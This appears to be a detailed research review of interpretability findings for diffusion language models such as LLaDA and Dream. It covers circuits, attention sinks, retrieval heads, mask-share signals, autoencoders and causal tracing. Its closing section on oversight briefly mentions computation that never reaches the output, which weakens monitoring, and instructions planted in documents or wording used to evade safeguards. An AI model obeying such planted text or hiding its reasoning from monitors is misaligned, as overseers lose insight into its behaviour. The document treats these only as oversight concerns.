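The gap nearly vanishes from Qwen to Dream, but LLaMA-2 already had almost no gap on the last two tasks. By this measure, LLaMA-2 resembles the diffusion models more than it resembles Qwen. The sharp specialisation may therefore be specific to Qwen rather than typical of autoregressive models.

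Labels for individual neurons add little. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the most common automatic label for DiffuLLaMA's active neurons in the first five layers was "synonyms for happiness or joy". Either the labels are wrong or these neurons have little to do with solving the puzzle.

An earlier version of the study, which covered only indirect object identification and Countdown, concluded that conversion preserves autoregressive mechanisms for local reasoning and reorganises them for global reasoning. This division looked clear with two tasks because one circuit moved slightly later and the other much earlier. The current version adds Greater-Than and semantic infilling, which fit the division least well. Kong and colleagues therefore describe "modest changes" even on tasks that depend on the preceding text, and limit their conclusions to these four tasks and two pairs of models.

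### Do induction heads survive conversion?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked what happens to induction heads during conversion. Kong and colleagues didn't test for them. Their method ranks edges by importance to a task, and an edge can remain important even if the heads it connects now do something else. An induction head could also remain intact without appearing in the top 1,000 edges, because none of the four tasks consists of continuing a repeated passage.

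In LLaMA-2's list for indirect object identification, head 15 in layer 5 feeds the key of head 30 in layer 6. The same edge appears in DiffuLLaMA's list, at nearly the same rank. This edge could be part of an induction circuit, since it uses K-composition, as the autoregressive induction circuit does, and the prompt contains a repeated name that an induction head could match. In LLaMA-2's list for Countdown, the same layer-5 head also feeds the key of a head in layer 7, as we would expect if it were a previous-token head that feeds into several later heads. But many circuits use K-composition, so we would still need to know whether the first head attends to the previous token and whether the second one copies.

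Even a positive answer would cover only the easy case, where the model predicts from a visible word and no text follows the gap. We still wouldn't know how the model copies when the word before the gap is hidden, or when the source comes later in the text.

We could learn more from a check that Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research ran on small autoregressive models, in a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches of the current token recovered about 65%, and including matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

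Running this check before and after conversion would show whether a head still follows the same rule. If matching the left neighbour explains the head equally well in Qwen and Dream, conversion has preserved it. If explaining the head in Dream requires a pattern that matches both neighbours, conversion has adapted it. If neither pattern helps explain the head, the model probably copies in some other way.

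Researchers could start with the DiffuLLaMA heads whose numbers match those already identified in LLaMA-2-7B, since the two models have the same layout. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) lists LLaMA-2-7B heads that matter when a prompt's examples give every sum as one too high. These include seven previous-token heads and six "function induction" heads, all in layers 27–31. Function induction heads apply an operation found in the examples instead of copying a token. The paper also lists ten function-vector heads, in layers 9–16. Following all three groups through conversion would show whether it affects copying and few-shot learning differently.

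The cleanest experiment would convert the small autoregressive models of Catruna and Radoi to masked diffusion, saving snapshots along the way and testing the same heads in each one. Researchers could then compare the converted models with the matching diffusion models trained from scratch, whose induction circuit is already known. Running the conversion with and without the one-position shift would show whether the shift keeps an inherited induction head useful.

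## How do large diffusion models find the relevant part of a prompt?

Large diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream seem to find the relevant part of a prompt with attention heads in their middle and deep layers. On hard tasks, the models do better when that part is close to the gap they are filling. No published work appears to have traced the whole mechanism in models of this size (7 or 8 billion parameters). The evidence comes from maps of where attention goes and from tests in which researchers add passages to the prompt, move the useful text, or append extra masks.

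### Attention sinks in autoregressive models

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. An induction head has nothing to copy if the current text hasn't occurred before. In an autoregressive model, such a head usually puts most of its attention on an attention sink, which is often the first token. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the softmax forces the head to attend somewhere and every later position can see the first token. If the first token has a score of 10 and 999 others have 0 (invented figures), it gets about 96% of the attention. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

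Autoregressive models depend heavily on their attention sinks. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to the strongest sinks in Llama 3.1 8B and in the diffusion models LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA (a multimodal model trained from LLaDA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
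|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (autoregressive) | 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LLaDA | 76 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| Dream | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| MMaDA | 54 | 53 | 54 | 37 |

Llama fails completely without its main sink, while the diffusion models perform almost as well after losing one. Rulli and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a diffusion model can compensate because it fills only the positions it is most confident about and leaves the others for later steps. The comparison may understate how much the diffusion models depend on sinks, because the researchers chose which positions to block based on the previous denoising step and could have missed a sink that had just moved.

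### High-attention positions that move

In an autoregressive model, the attention sink stays at the same position. Rulli and colleagues found that in LLaDA it tends to shift to the right as the model finishes each block, while in Dream it often starts at the rightmost mask and moves left. In MMaDA it mostly stays in place. Since MMaDA started from LLaDA's weights, masked diffusion alone evidently doesn't make sinks move.

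Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, describe the same movement in LLaDA and Dream, and call it attention floating. They measured how much attention each position $j$ receives in a layer by averaging over the layer's $m$ heads and over all $n$ positions that attend to it:

$$A_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{h=1}^{m}A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

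A position counts as high-attention if $A_j$ exceeds the average for the other positions by a set threshold. The researchers repeated the measurement at every denoising step. In one example, the first layer's peak stayed around position 17 until step 14, then moved to around position 34, and reached position 46 after step 26. The last layer had fewer peaks, in different places. In LLaDA and Dream, the high-attention positions together took a smaller share of attention than the first token alone did in Llama and Qwen.

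Some of this movement is expected, because a diffusion model's input changes at every step as masks turn into words, and every position can respond to the change. In an autoregressive model, the first token can attend only to itself, so later tokens cannot alter its keys and values.

The tokens that attract the attention, called sinks, carry little meaning. Dai and colleagues found that 61% of them were line breaks, 29% were end-of-text markers and only 2% were mask tokens. Rulli and colleagues found a much larger share of masks, 37% of the sinks in LLaDA and 32% in Dream. The results may differ because Rulli and colleagues looked for sinks in each head separately, while Dai and colleagues averaged the heads first, which can hide a sink that only a few heads use.

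### Length and angle

To find out why some positions attract so much attention, Dai and colleagues split each attention score into the lengths of the query and key vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$q\cdot k=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta$$

For any one query, the query's length $\lVert q\rVert$ is the same at every position, so only the key's length and its angle to the query can favour one position over another. Suppose the query has length 10 (all figures are invented). A line break with a key of length 4 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 20. A content word with a key of length 8 and a cosine of 0.2 scores 16, which is lower despite the longer key because the angle to the query is wider.

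In the early layers, high-attention positions didn't stand out clearly on this measure. They stood out most in the middle layers, where both length and angle contributed. After about layer 20, the length term worked against them, so their remaining advantage came from angle alone, and the scores of other tokens rose. The deep layers therefore resemble autoregressive models, where earlier work had traced the sink's advantage mainly to angle. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) likewise reports that the moving sink in diffusion models consistently has the smallest norm, as sinks in autoregressive models do.

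Dai and colleagues conclude that shallow layers use line breaks and similar tokens to build a framework for the text, and that deep layers attend more to content. Their evidence for the claim about shallow layers is weak, because structural tokens stand out most in the middle layers. They also read the pattern from heat maps and don't report how large the shift is.

### Retrieval heads in the middle and deep layers

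Averages over all heads can't show which heads find the answer, so researchers hide a fact in a long text and ask a question about it. A retrieval head is one that attends to the fact while the model copies it into the answer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the usual score. A head gets credit for a token in the fact if it attends to that token more than to any other when the model writes it. If the fact has three tokens and the head does this for two, it scores 2/3 on that text.

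A retrieval head copies, as an induction head does, but the test for retrieval heads doesn't require the words before the answer to occur twice. *DySCO* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of heads in autoregressive models are typically retrieval heads. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which disabling the 50 most influential retrieval heads lowered performance on step-by-step reasoning by up to 50%.

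For the diffusion models, Dai and colleagues scored each head by how often the hidden fact was among the $k$ positions that the head attended to most while the model produced its final answer. The high-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and deep layers. This fits the order that Catruna and Radoi found in small diffusion models, where earlier heads gather local context and later heads search for a match. But Dai and colleagues didn't disable these high-scoring heads, so their results don't show whether the answers depend on them. The closest evidence comes from *Global Context Guidance*, which removed heads that attend over long distances, whether or not they retrieve anything.

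### Do diffusion models gain more from supplied passages?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Dai and colleagues tested four models on five sets of factual questions, with and without such passages. Kim and Ye (2026), in *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models*, later ran the same five benchmarks on models from the same four families. The table gives each model's average over ten scores, two per benchmark. One is accuracy or exact match, and the other is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The averages for Kim and Ye are calculated from their individual scores.

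| Model | Dai and colleagues: without → with passages | Gain | Kim and Ye: without → with passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.9 → 36.3 | 7.4 | 31.3 → 37.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 28.1 → 37.7 | 9.6 | 27.3 → 36.9 | 9.6 |
| Dream | 26.2 → 39.4 | 13.2 | 24.2 → 38.3 | 14.1 |
| LLaDA | 22.5 → 48.2 | 25.7 | 18.3 → 24.0 | 5.7 |

Dai and colleagues report that diffusion models gain more than twice as much from passages as autoregressive models, an average of 19.5 points compared with 8.5. LLaDA accounts for most of that difference, but Kim and Ye didn't reproduce its result. In their test, LLaDA gained no more than Llama. The other three models had similar results in both studies.

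The two tests of LLaDA differ in several ways. Kim and Ye used samples of 1,000 questions per benchmark and scored exact matches, so a single extra word could make an answer count as wrong. They also gave LLaDA no example answers in its prompt but gave the other models three. Strict matching can't fully explain the gap between the two studies' results, because F1 is more forgiving and differs almost as much. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, LLaDA's F1 with passages was 59.8 in one study and 31.9 in the other.

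LLaDA's use of passages also depends heavily on how it generates the answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potentials of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Diffusion Language Models*, found that diffusion models' answers can drift away from the question, and traced this to the denoising strategy. Kim and Ye changed the strategy by having the model predict each token twice, with and without the passages, and combining the two sets of scores:

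$$\ell=\ell_{\text{without}}+\lambda\,(\ell_{\text{with}}-\ell_{\text{without}})$$

With $\lambda=1$, this is ordinary generation from the passages. Kim and Ye set $\lambda$ separately for each token, always below 1, and raised it when the passages changed the prediction a lot and left the model confident. LLaDA's average rose from 24.0 to 35.3 with the same weights and passages. LLaDA therefore did better in their set-up when it relied on the passages less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is unusually good at using them.

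### Does moving attention cause the gain?

Even the gains that both studies found don't show that moving attention helps. The models were trained differently, and the diffusion models start from lower scores. A passage can't improve an answer that a model would have got right without it, so a model with a lower starting score has more room to improve.

On Natural Questions, Dai and colleagues found that Qwen, Llama and Dream had similar accuracy without passages (15–17%), which makes their gains easier to compare. With passages, accuracy rose by 19 points for Qwen, 20 for Llama and 21 for Dream. Dream and Qwen both started with an F1 of 27, and Dream gained 26 points to Qwen's 23. These results suggest at most a small advantage for Dream.

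Dream and Qwen are also the best-matched pair across all five benchmarks, because Dream began as a Qwen model. Dream gained about 4 points more than Qwen in both studies, but roughly half or more of that difference came from Dream's lower starting score. With passages, Dream finished only 1.3 to 1.7 points ahead. An advantage of this size could come from reading in both directions, Dream's additional training, or the way it generates text.

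Dai and colleagues also estimated how information flows between parts of the prompt. They combined each layer's attention with the residual stream in equal parts and multiplied the results across layers. When they changed the position of the document containing the answer among ten documents, the strongest flow moved with it in LLaDA and Dream but stayed at the first token in Llama and Qwen. Llama clearly uses the documents, though, since they more than double its accuracy on Natural Questions. The calculation includes attention weights but not the values, so it can make an attention sink look important even if almost no information comes from it, and it can miss a few heads that retrieve the answer.

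No experiment has yet changed the movement itself. Blocking sinks comes closest, but Rulli and colleagues did this on mathematics and programming, without supplied passages. *One Token Is Enough* proposes giving the model a dedicated sink token because moving sinks may make generation less stable, contrary to the view that movement helps. Such a token would allow a better test. If a model with the token used passages as well as one whose sinks move, the movement would be unlikely to explain the gains.

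### A strong bias towards nearby text

Piskorz and colleagues judged LLaDA and Dream's use of their prompts much less favourably. In their word-choice test, where only the examples reveal the rule, they grouped the useful examples in one block among irrelevant ones and varied the block's position. Both models were most accurate when the block came right before the question, and accuracy fell steadily as the block moved further away.

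This could have been a bias toward the end of the prompt, so the researchers also moved the question. Accuracy was still highest when the useful examples were near the question, so the effect depends on distance from the gap. Dream generally did better with examples to the left of the gap, as we might expect since it began as an autoregressive model.

Large diffusion models may rely on nearby words because those words are usually visible during training. At noise level $t$, both of a hidden token's neighbours are hidden with probability $t^2$, which averages 1/3 over all noise levels, so two-thirds of the training signal comes from tokens with at least one visible neighbour. The small diffusion models, whose induction circuit used only two tokens on either side of the gap, also trained mostly on such cases. Piskorz and colleagues instead suspect the training loss, because its weight of $1/t$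 favours texts with few hidden tokens, where the neighbouring words are often enough to predict the missing one. However, that weight only makes all noise levels count equally.

### How extra masks distract

Extra masks after the answer also hurt LLaDA's performance on this test, far more than extra dots do, if the model fills all the masks in one step. Piskorz and colleagues found that the harm generally grew with the number of irrelevant examples, and that it was greatest on the tasks where additional examples helped most. Both results suggest that masks interfere with reading the context.

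To see what the predictions depended on, the researchers added 50 masks and measured how strongly the answer's score responded to small changes in each token's embedding. The table gives the average response per token, on a normalised scale.

| Model | Extra masks | Last 50 ordinary tokens | All ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, before instruction tuning | 0.234 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| LLaDA, after instruction tuning | 0.220 | 0.057 | 0.017 |
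| Dream, before instruction tuning | 0.282 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Dream responds to the masks as strongly as LLaDA does but loses far less accuracy, so a strong response doesn't have to do much damage. Rulli and colleagues found that masks were nearly as common among Dream's sinks as among LLaDA's, which supports the same conclusion. Attention drawn to masks may be part of the problem, but something else must limit Dream's loss of accuracy.

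Filling the masks over 40 steps avoids the harm but takes 40 passes, while fine-tuning works in fewer steps. The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA on pairs of inputs with the same prompt and partly hidden answer but different numbers of extra masks, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}}$$

The first term rewards the right answer in both versions. The second penalises the total variation distance between the two predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.7 with few masks and 0.4 with many, and the lost 0.3 goes to "C". The distance is then 0.3.

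About 1,200 steps of training with the full loss on general instructions, which didn't include the test tasks, made LLaDA more robust to extra masks. Training with only the first term of the loss didn't. The full loss also reduced the bias towards nearby text in the version of LLaDA without instruction tuning. These results suggest that both problems come from training and aren't fixed limits of the architecture.

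### Do the two studies conflict?

Dai and colleagues found that LLaDA and Dream were less sensitive than autoregressive models to the position of the useful document, and that irrelevant documents hurt the diffusion models less. These results seem to contradict those of Piskorz and colleagues, but the tasks make different demands. The document test requires the model to find the one passage that contains the answer, while the rule test requires it to combine several examples and apply what they have in common to new words.

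Piskorz and colleagues chose the rule test because ordinary retrieval was too easy to reveal a position bias at the lengths these models trained on. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) supports that choice. On questions about several documents, Dream scored perfectly at all ten evidence positions tested in prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens. In prompts of 8,000 tokens or more, it did better when the evidence was near the answer. A model that shows a strong position bias on a harder task can therefore show none on an easy one.

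The number of masks also differs. Kim and Ye, who say they follow the decoding settings of Dai and colleagues, used at most 32 answer tokens and 32 denoising steps. The model fills in about one token per step, gradually removing the distracting masks, much as in the 40-step test that restored LLaDA's accuracy. The document test was therefore unlikely to reveal the harm that Piskorz and colleagues found when LLaDA filled every mask at once.

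Both findings can be right, but they don't support the same general claim. Diffusion models may be less sensitive to position than autoregressive models when they look up a fact, but still use distant examples poorly when they infer a rule. We also can't use the rule test to check whether moving attention helps, because the answer is a single token that the model fills in one step, leaving no later step in which attention could move.

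## Which research methods have to change for diffusion models?

Most interpretability methods built for autoregressive models also run on diffusion models, but the results depend on three choices that researchers don't face with autoregressive models: which denoising step to examine, which positions to mask, and at which position to read the answer.

In LLaDA, the activations at every position can change whenever a word replaces a mask, so "layer 10 at 'raised'" refers to a series of vectors, rather than the single vector it refers to in an autoregressive model.

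The number of steps can change the conclusion, as it did when Kong and colleagues measured the depth of Dream's circuit for infilling. The position at which to read the output is easier to get right, but also easier to overlook. Dream's outputs are shifted by one position, so reading the output at the mask gives the prediction for the following word.

### A signal that tracks the masks

Catruna and Radoi found a reason to worry about mask layout. They trained a linear probe to estimate the share of masked tokens in the whole text from the residual stream at a single position. The probe's R², the share of the variation that its estimates account for, is about 0 on the input embeddings. After the first layer's attention, it is 0.82 to 0.91 in all six of their small diffusion models, at both masked and visible positions.

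In principle, one attention layer is enough to estimate what share of the text is masked. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the text returns the average of all the value vectors. If mask tokens have a distinctive value vector, that average shifts in proportion to their share.

To test whether this signal affects predictions, Catruna and Radoi kept the visible words around a gap fixed and added masks only at distant positions. The prediction's entropy rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. This alone is weak evidence that the signal has an effect, because every added mask also hides a word that might have helped. If masks hide the other mentions of interest rates in an article about central banks, a good model should give "rates" a lower probability whether or not it keeps track of the masks.

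Patching is stronger evidence because it doesn't change the text. Catruna and Radoi copied the part of the residual stream that lies along the mask-share direction from a heavily masked run into the same position in a lightly masked run. The distant words were still visible in the lightly masked run, so the text could not explain a rise in entropy. Entropy still rose in all six models, by 13% to 88% of the difference between the two runs and by about 40% on average. For example, if entropy were 3.0 nats in the lightly masked run and 3.4 in the heavily masked one (invented figures), a 40% rise on this scale would bring it to 3.16. A change of the same size in a random direction had little effect.

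Catruna and Radoi expected only a partial recovery, since later layers can recompute the true share from the unpatched positions. What the direction represents is less certain. Other things vary with the number of masks, such as how much useful context the model has found, and these could lie partly along the same direction. A random direction is also an easy control to beat, and one that the model is known to use for something else would be harder.

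The finding is compatible with the theory of Ou and colleagues, in which masked diffusion needs no explicit time input. The network can compute the share of masks from the text it receives, without being given the noise level $t$, and that share is enough to estimate $t$. In a text of 512 tokens with a masking probability of 0.5, the share of masks typically differs from 0.5 by only about 2 percentage points. Catruna and Radoi therefore call the signal an implicit timestep. In the theory, a perfect predictor gains nothing from a separate time input, but this doesn't explain how an imperfect network reaches its predictions. A rough estimate of the mask share may be an easy way for such a network to judge how confident to be.

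### Controls for masks and steps

If the mask share affects confidence, two prompts with different numbers of masks aren't directly comparable, even if the words of interest are the same. The simplest control is to keep the masks in the same places and change only visible words. If the experiment has to reveal or hide something near the gap, adding or removing masks far away can keep the total constant, as in Catruna and Radoi's visibility tests. In an ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over texts with fewer masks changes the mask signal as well as removing the head's contribution.

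Denoising steps need a different control. In LLaDA, only tokens pass from one step to the next, and the network computes every internal vector afresh. An intervention at one step can therefore affect later steps only by changing which tokens the sampler keeps. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, suppress facts in LLaDA by adding a correction to the residual stream. Applied at every step, the correction lowered the log-probability of the unwanted answers by 83 nats. Applied at a single step, it lowered it by 32. (DiffusionGemma also passes its previous probabilities forward, so an intervention there has a second route to later steps.)

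The order in which the sampler fills positions can matter even more. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, tested Dream on 800 GSM8K questions, filling in one token per step. It got 8% right when it filled positions in random order and 59% when it filled those with the lowest-entropy predictions first.

After intervening partway through generation, an experimenter can either let the sampler continue freely or feed the same partly filled texts to the runs with and without the intervention. Letting the sampler continue shows how the intervention affects the finished answer. But once the two runs contain different words, later differences in their internal vectors may come from those words rather than directly from the intervention. Feeding both runs the same texts isolates the computation within a step, but it can't show how an early change builds up over later steps. A study of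 mechanisms will usually need both methods.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, stands for something people can recognise. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features at six layers of each of two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, and two autoregressive models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B.

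Researchers training autoencoders on diffusion models had to decide which positions to learn from, because a vector at a mask serves a different function from a vector at a visible word. They trained one set of autoencoders on masked positions and another on visible ones, using texts at random noise levels for both. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) describes autoencoders for LLaDA, Dream and other models, and samples evenly across masking rates because the vectors vary with the rate.

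To test an autoencoder, Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own vectors with the autoencoder's approximations and measured the change in loss. This usually raises the loss in autoregressive models, but in the early layers of Dream and LLaDA it sometimes lowered the loss when the approximation used few features. A perfect copy would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss means that the autoencoder misrepresented the model by dropping or altering something that had been making predictions worse.

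Their other measure, explained variance, can also overstate how well an autoencoder works. It compares the squared error with the vectors' total squared length instead of their variance around the mean. Near the input, the vectors at masked positions are very similar because they all start from the same embedding. Suppose each vector has a shared part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, an individual part of length 3 (invented figures). An autoencoder that reproduced only the shared part would score $1-9/109$, or about 0.92, without capturing anything that distinguishes one masked position from another.

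The features vary in quality. GPT-4o-mini described each feature, then used the description to predict which passages would activate the feature. In the published examples, its predictions were right 100% of the time for a feature that responds to the letters "ht", 93% for one about the Internet of Things, and 29% for a supposed detector of the letter "e".

Features give some control over the output. Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction to the residual stream at each of 30 denoising steps and scored the text for how much more it expressed the concept and how fluent it stayed. At the deepest layer tested, Dream's best score was 0.38, against −0.02 for Qwen, though at layer 14 Qwen led by 0.14 to 0.11. Some of Dream's advantage may come from receiving more steering in total, because the direction was added at every position in every step, and matching the strength of each addition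 doesn't match the total.

The autoencoders also showed that the features at a position kept changing after Dream had fixed its token, especially in deep layers and when the sampler first filled the positions where the model was most certain. A vector recorded from the finished text is therefore not the one that led the model to choose the word. Researchers who want to explain the choice have to record the vector at the step when the model made it.

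We can use a feature to identify what a position represents, but not where that content came from. If a feature for interest rates is active at a masked position, the model may have picked up the topic from the prompt, or it may have learned in training that banks raise interest rates. To find out, we would have to change the relevant word in the prompt, keep the masks in place and see whether the feature changes too. The steering experiments can't answer this question because they used neutral openings such as "Once upon a time" to avoid any influence from the prompt.

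### Causal tracing of stored facts

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The experimenter corrupts a prompt until the model no longer produces the right answer, then restores internal vectors from the intact run to find which ones recover it. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) used it in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* to study how LLaDA and Dream recall facts that the prompt doesn't contain.

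Take "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of [MASK]". The damaged version also masks "The Eiffel Tower". The effect of restoring a set of vectors is

$$\mathrm{IE}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{damaged}}}{p_{\text{intact}}-p_{\text{damaged}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the right answer. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the intact run, 0.05 in the damaged run and 0.65 after restoration (invented figures), the effect is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. The table gives average results for LLaDA when Guo and colleagues restored vectors at the subject of the sentence, which is "The Eiffel Tower" in this example.

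| Restored at the subject | Effect |
|---|---|
| Layer-0 attention | 0.24 |
| Layer-0 MLP | −0.02 |
| MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.78 |
| Layer-0 attention and MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.94 |
| Everything in layers 0–8 | 0.94 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that attention in layer 0 brings the wording of the relation ("is in the city of") to the subject, and that the next eight MLPs use the combination to look up the fact. An autoregressive model can't do this, because the subject's position can't attend to words on its right. To test this conclusion, they let the subject attend only to the words of the relation in layer 0, which preserved 84% of the attention effect. Letting it attend only to itself preserved 3%. The 84% figure has a standard error of 0.044 on an effect of 0.199, so the true share could plausibly be as low as half.

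Other tests support the conclusion. In a separate retrieval task with no masks, the vector at an entity's position was enough to pick out the passage about the right relation from four passages about that entity. Removing the information that layer 0 had brought in from the relation's words reduced this choice to chance, but the vector was still enough to identify the entity every time. The lookup also depends on which end of the fact is visible. When Guo and colleagues edited facts in LLaDA in the forward direction only, the model's accuracy on reversed questions stayed at about 22%. Editing in both directions and varying the visible wording raised it to 63%.

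Restoring several layers together can give misleading results. Restoring ten adjacent layers at a time seemed to reveal a second site at layers 18–25. But restoring any single layer there had little effect, and when Guo and colleagues restored the early layers while keeping the late ones in their damaged state, the effect fell from 0.95 to 0.02. The late layers apparently pass on a fact that the early ones have already retrieved, and it reaches the masked position only around layers 25–28. In the small induction circuit, by contrast, the masked position collects information about its neighbours in the first layer and then searches for a match.

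Dream's results were broadly similar, although its early attention effect spanned layers 0–5 and another effect appeared at the relation's words in layers 18–23. The agreement is useful because Dream, unlike LLaDA, was converted from an autoregressive model.

Masking the subject hides its identity but also changes the mask-share signal. In a ten-token prompt with one mask, masking three more tokens raises the share from 10% to 40%. The restored vectors may then bring back the signal of a lightly masked text along with the fact, and greater confidence alone could raise the probability of the right answer. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the model still needs the fact to answer "Paris", but it could inflate the measured effect.

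Yao and colleagues avoided extra masks by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, which has the opposite drawback of producing inputs unlike anything in training. They located facts in a different part of LLaDA, the residual stream at layers 8–19, and at the second and third of eight denoising steps. MLPs had much smaller effects. Their heat maps average results for only eight facts, all about fictitious people whom a fine-tuned version of LLaDA had learned about. They also measured the effect on *later* steps. Only tokens carry over between steps, so this measure depends on whether the restored vector changed a token the sampler kept. The timing may therefore show when useful words became fixed rather than when the network retrieved the fact. The two maps measure different things, so we shouldn't treat either as *the* location of a fact.

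Replacing the subject with another that has the same number of tokens would avoid both drawbacks, because it adds no masks and the input is still ordinary text. "The Brandenburg Gate", for instance, would work if the tokenizer splits it into as many tokens as the original name.

### Attribution across denoising steps

Attribution methods estimate how much each word of the prompt contributes to a prediction without a separate intervention for each word. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) extends one such method, integrated gradients, to any layer and denoising step. Kong and colleagues used a related technique to score connections between components. Aswal and Hudelot tested their method only on DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model converted from GPT-2, so the results may not hold for models the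 size of LLaDA.

The method compares the vectors $a$ in a chosen layer with the vectors $a'$ in the same layer after masking the whole prompt. The tokens generated so far stay the same. It then moves from $a'$ to $a$ in small increments and adds up how strongly the score $F$, based on the log-probability of the answer, responds to each part of the change:

$$(a-a')\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\,d\alpha$$

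The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each number in the first vector by the matching number in the second. The shares add up to the prompt's total effect on the score. If a three-word prompt raises the score by 2, the words' shares might be 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3 (invented figures), where the negative share means that the last word lowers the answer's score.

The most informative of the three tests used puzzles about invented categories, such as "every yerpus is a zumpus", where knowledge from outside the prompt is no help. The model had to follow a chain of such statements to choose between two answers. Aswal and Hudelot subtracted the attribution for the wrong answer from that for the right one, which should largely cancel the effect of anything that makes the model more confident in general. Attribution concentrated on the statements in the correct chain, about as strongly in the 69 puzzles the model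 got wrong as in the 286 it got right. Its errors therefore don't seem to come from relying on the wrong statements. The analysis left out 145 puzzles in which the model wrote about the wrong subject or named something that wasn't an option, and those failures could have a different cause.

In the second test, the model filled in the third sentence of a five-sentence story. It used the text on both sides but drew more on the left, perhaps because of GPT-2's left-to-right training. At the first denoising steps, how much the model relied on the context was unrelated to the quality of its sentence, but the two became more closely related at later steps. The third test examined why the model said "yes" too often when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. "Yes" and "no" answers drew on the prompt at about the same depth, just above layer 7 of 24, which ruled out a difference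 in depth as the explanation.

The score in the story and word-meaning tests has a weakness specific to masked diffusion. By default, it uses tokens that the model has already filled in, which are visible to the network. Masked diffusion training normally scores only hidden tokens, so the output at a visible one can be unreliable. When Aswal and Hudelot checked the reading position, the top prediction matched the token already there only 79% of the time. Hiding each token again before scoring it would be safer, although that would change the mask layout slightly. The score also can't be computed until the model has filled in at least one answer token, which excluded 22% of the steps in the word-meaning test.

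Attribution also can't show whether an answer came from the prompt. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" comes from the weights, but the words "Eiffel Tower" would still receive a large share of the attribution because they determine which fact the model recalls. Aswal and Hudelot themselves recommend the method as a first check that takes little compute, to be followed by interventions.

### Setting the prompt against stored knowledge

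A prompt that contradicts a stored fact would separate the two sources better than any of these methods does on its own. For example:

In this story, the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in [MASK].

The prompt supports "Rome" and stored knowledge supports "Paris", so the experimenter should measure $\log p(\text{Rome})-\log p(\text{Paris})$. As in the puzzle test, a general change in confidence should have little effect on this difference. The experimenter could replace "Rome" with "Oslo", then restore the original vectors one position and layer at a time. If restoring a vector brings "Rome" back, the model carries information from the prompt at that position and layer. Replacing both mentions of the tower with another landmark would test the stored fact instead. Neither replacement adds a mask if the old and new names have the same number of tokens.

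With a single mask, the model answers in one step, so the decoding order can't interfere. Repeating the comparison with a longer answer, on identical partly filled texts, would show whether the balance between prompt and memory shifts as words are filled in. The comparison could also test induction. The words "is in" come before both "Rome" and the gap, so an induction head in LLaDA should attend from the gap to "Rome". If ablating that head moved the answer towards "Paris", that would be evidence that induction helps a large diffusion model use its prompt when the prompt contradicts its memory.

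## Why does this matter for overseeing AI systems?

Knowing how models learn from their prompts matters for oversight because a prompt can change a model's behavior after its developers have finished testing it. Few people rely on diffusion models yet, so for these models this is mostly a reason to prepare. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a Google DeepMind study from June 2026, suggests that people can monitor DiffusionGemma about as well as its autoregressive parent by reading its output. The study also found steps in the model's computation that never appear in the final text.

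### From prompts to oversight

Developers test a model by giving it prompts and checking its answers. After release, the weights stay the same, but users supply prompts that the developers never tried. Worked examples in a prompt can teach the model a new task. A document may contain instructions that the user didn't write. Some people word their prompts to get around the model's safeguards. Overseers can't detect these effects by comparing the weights before and after, so they need to know which part of the prompt affected the answer, and preferably how.

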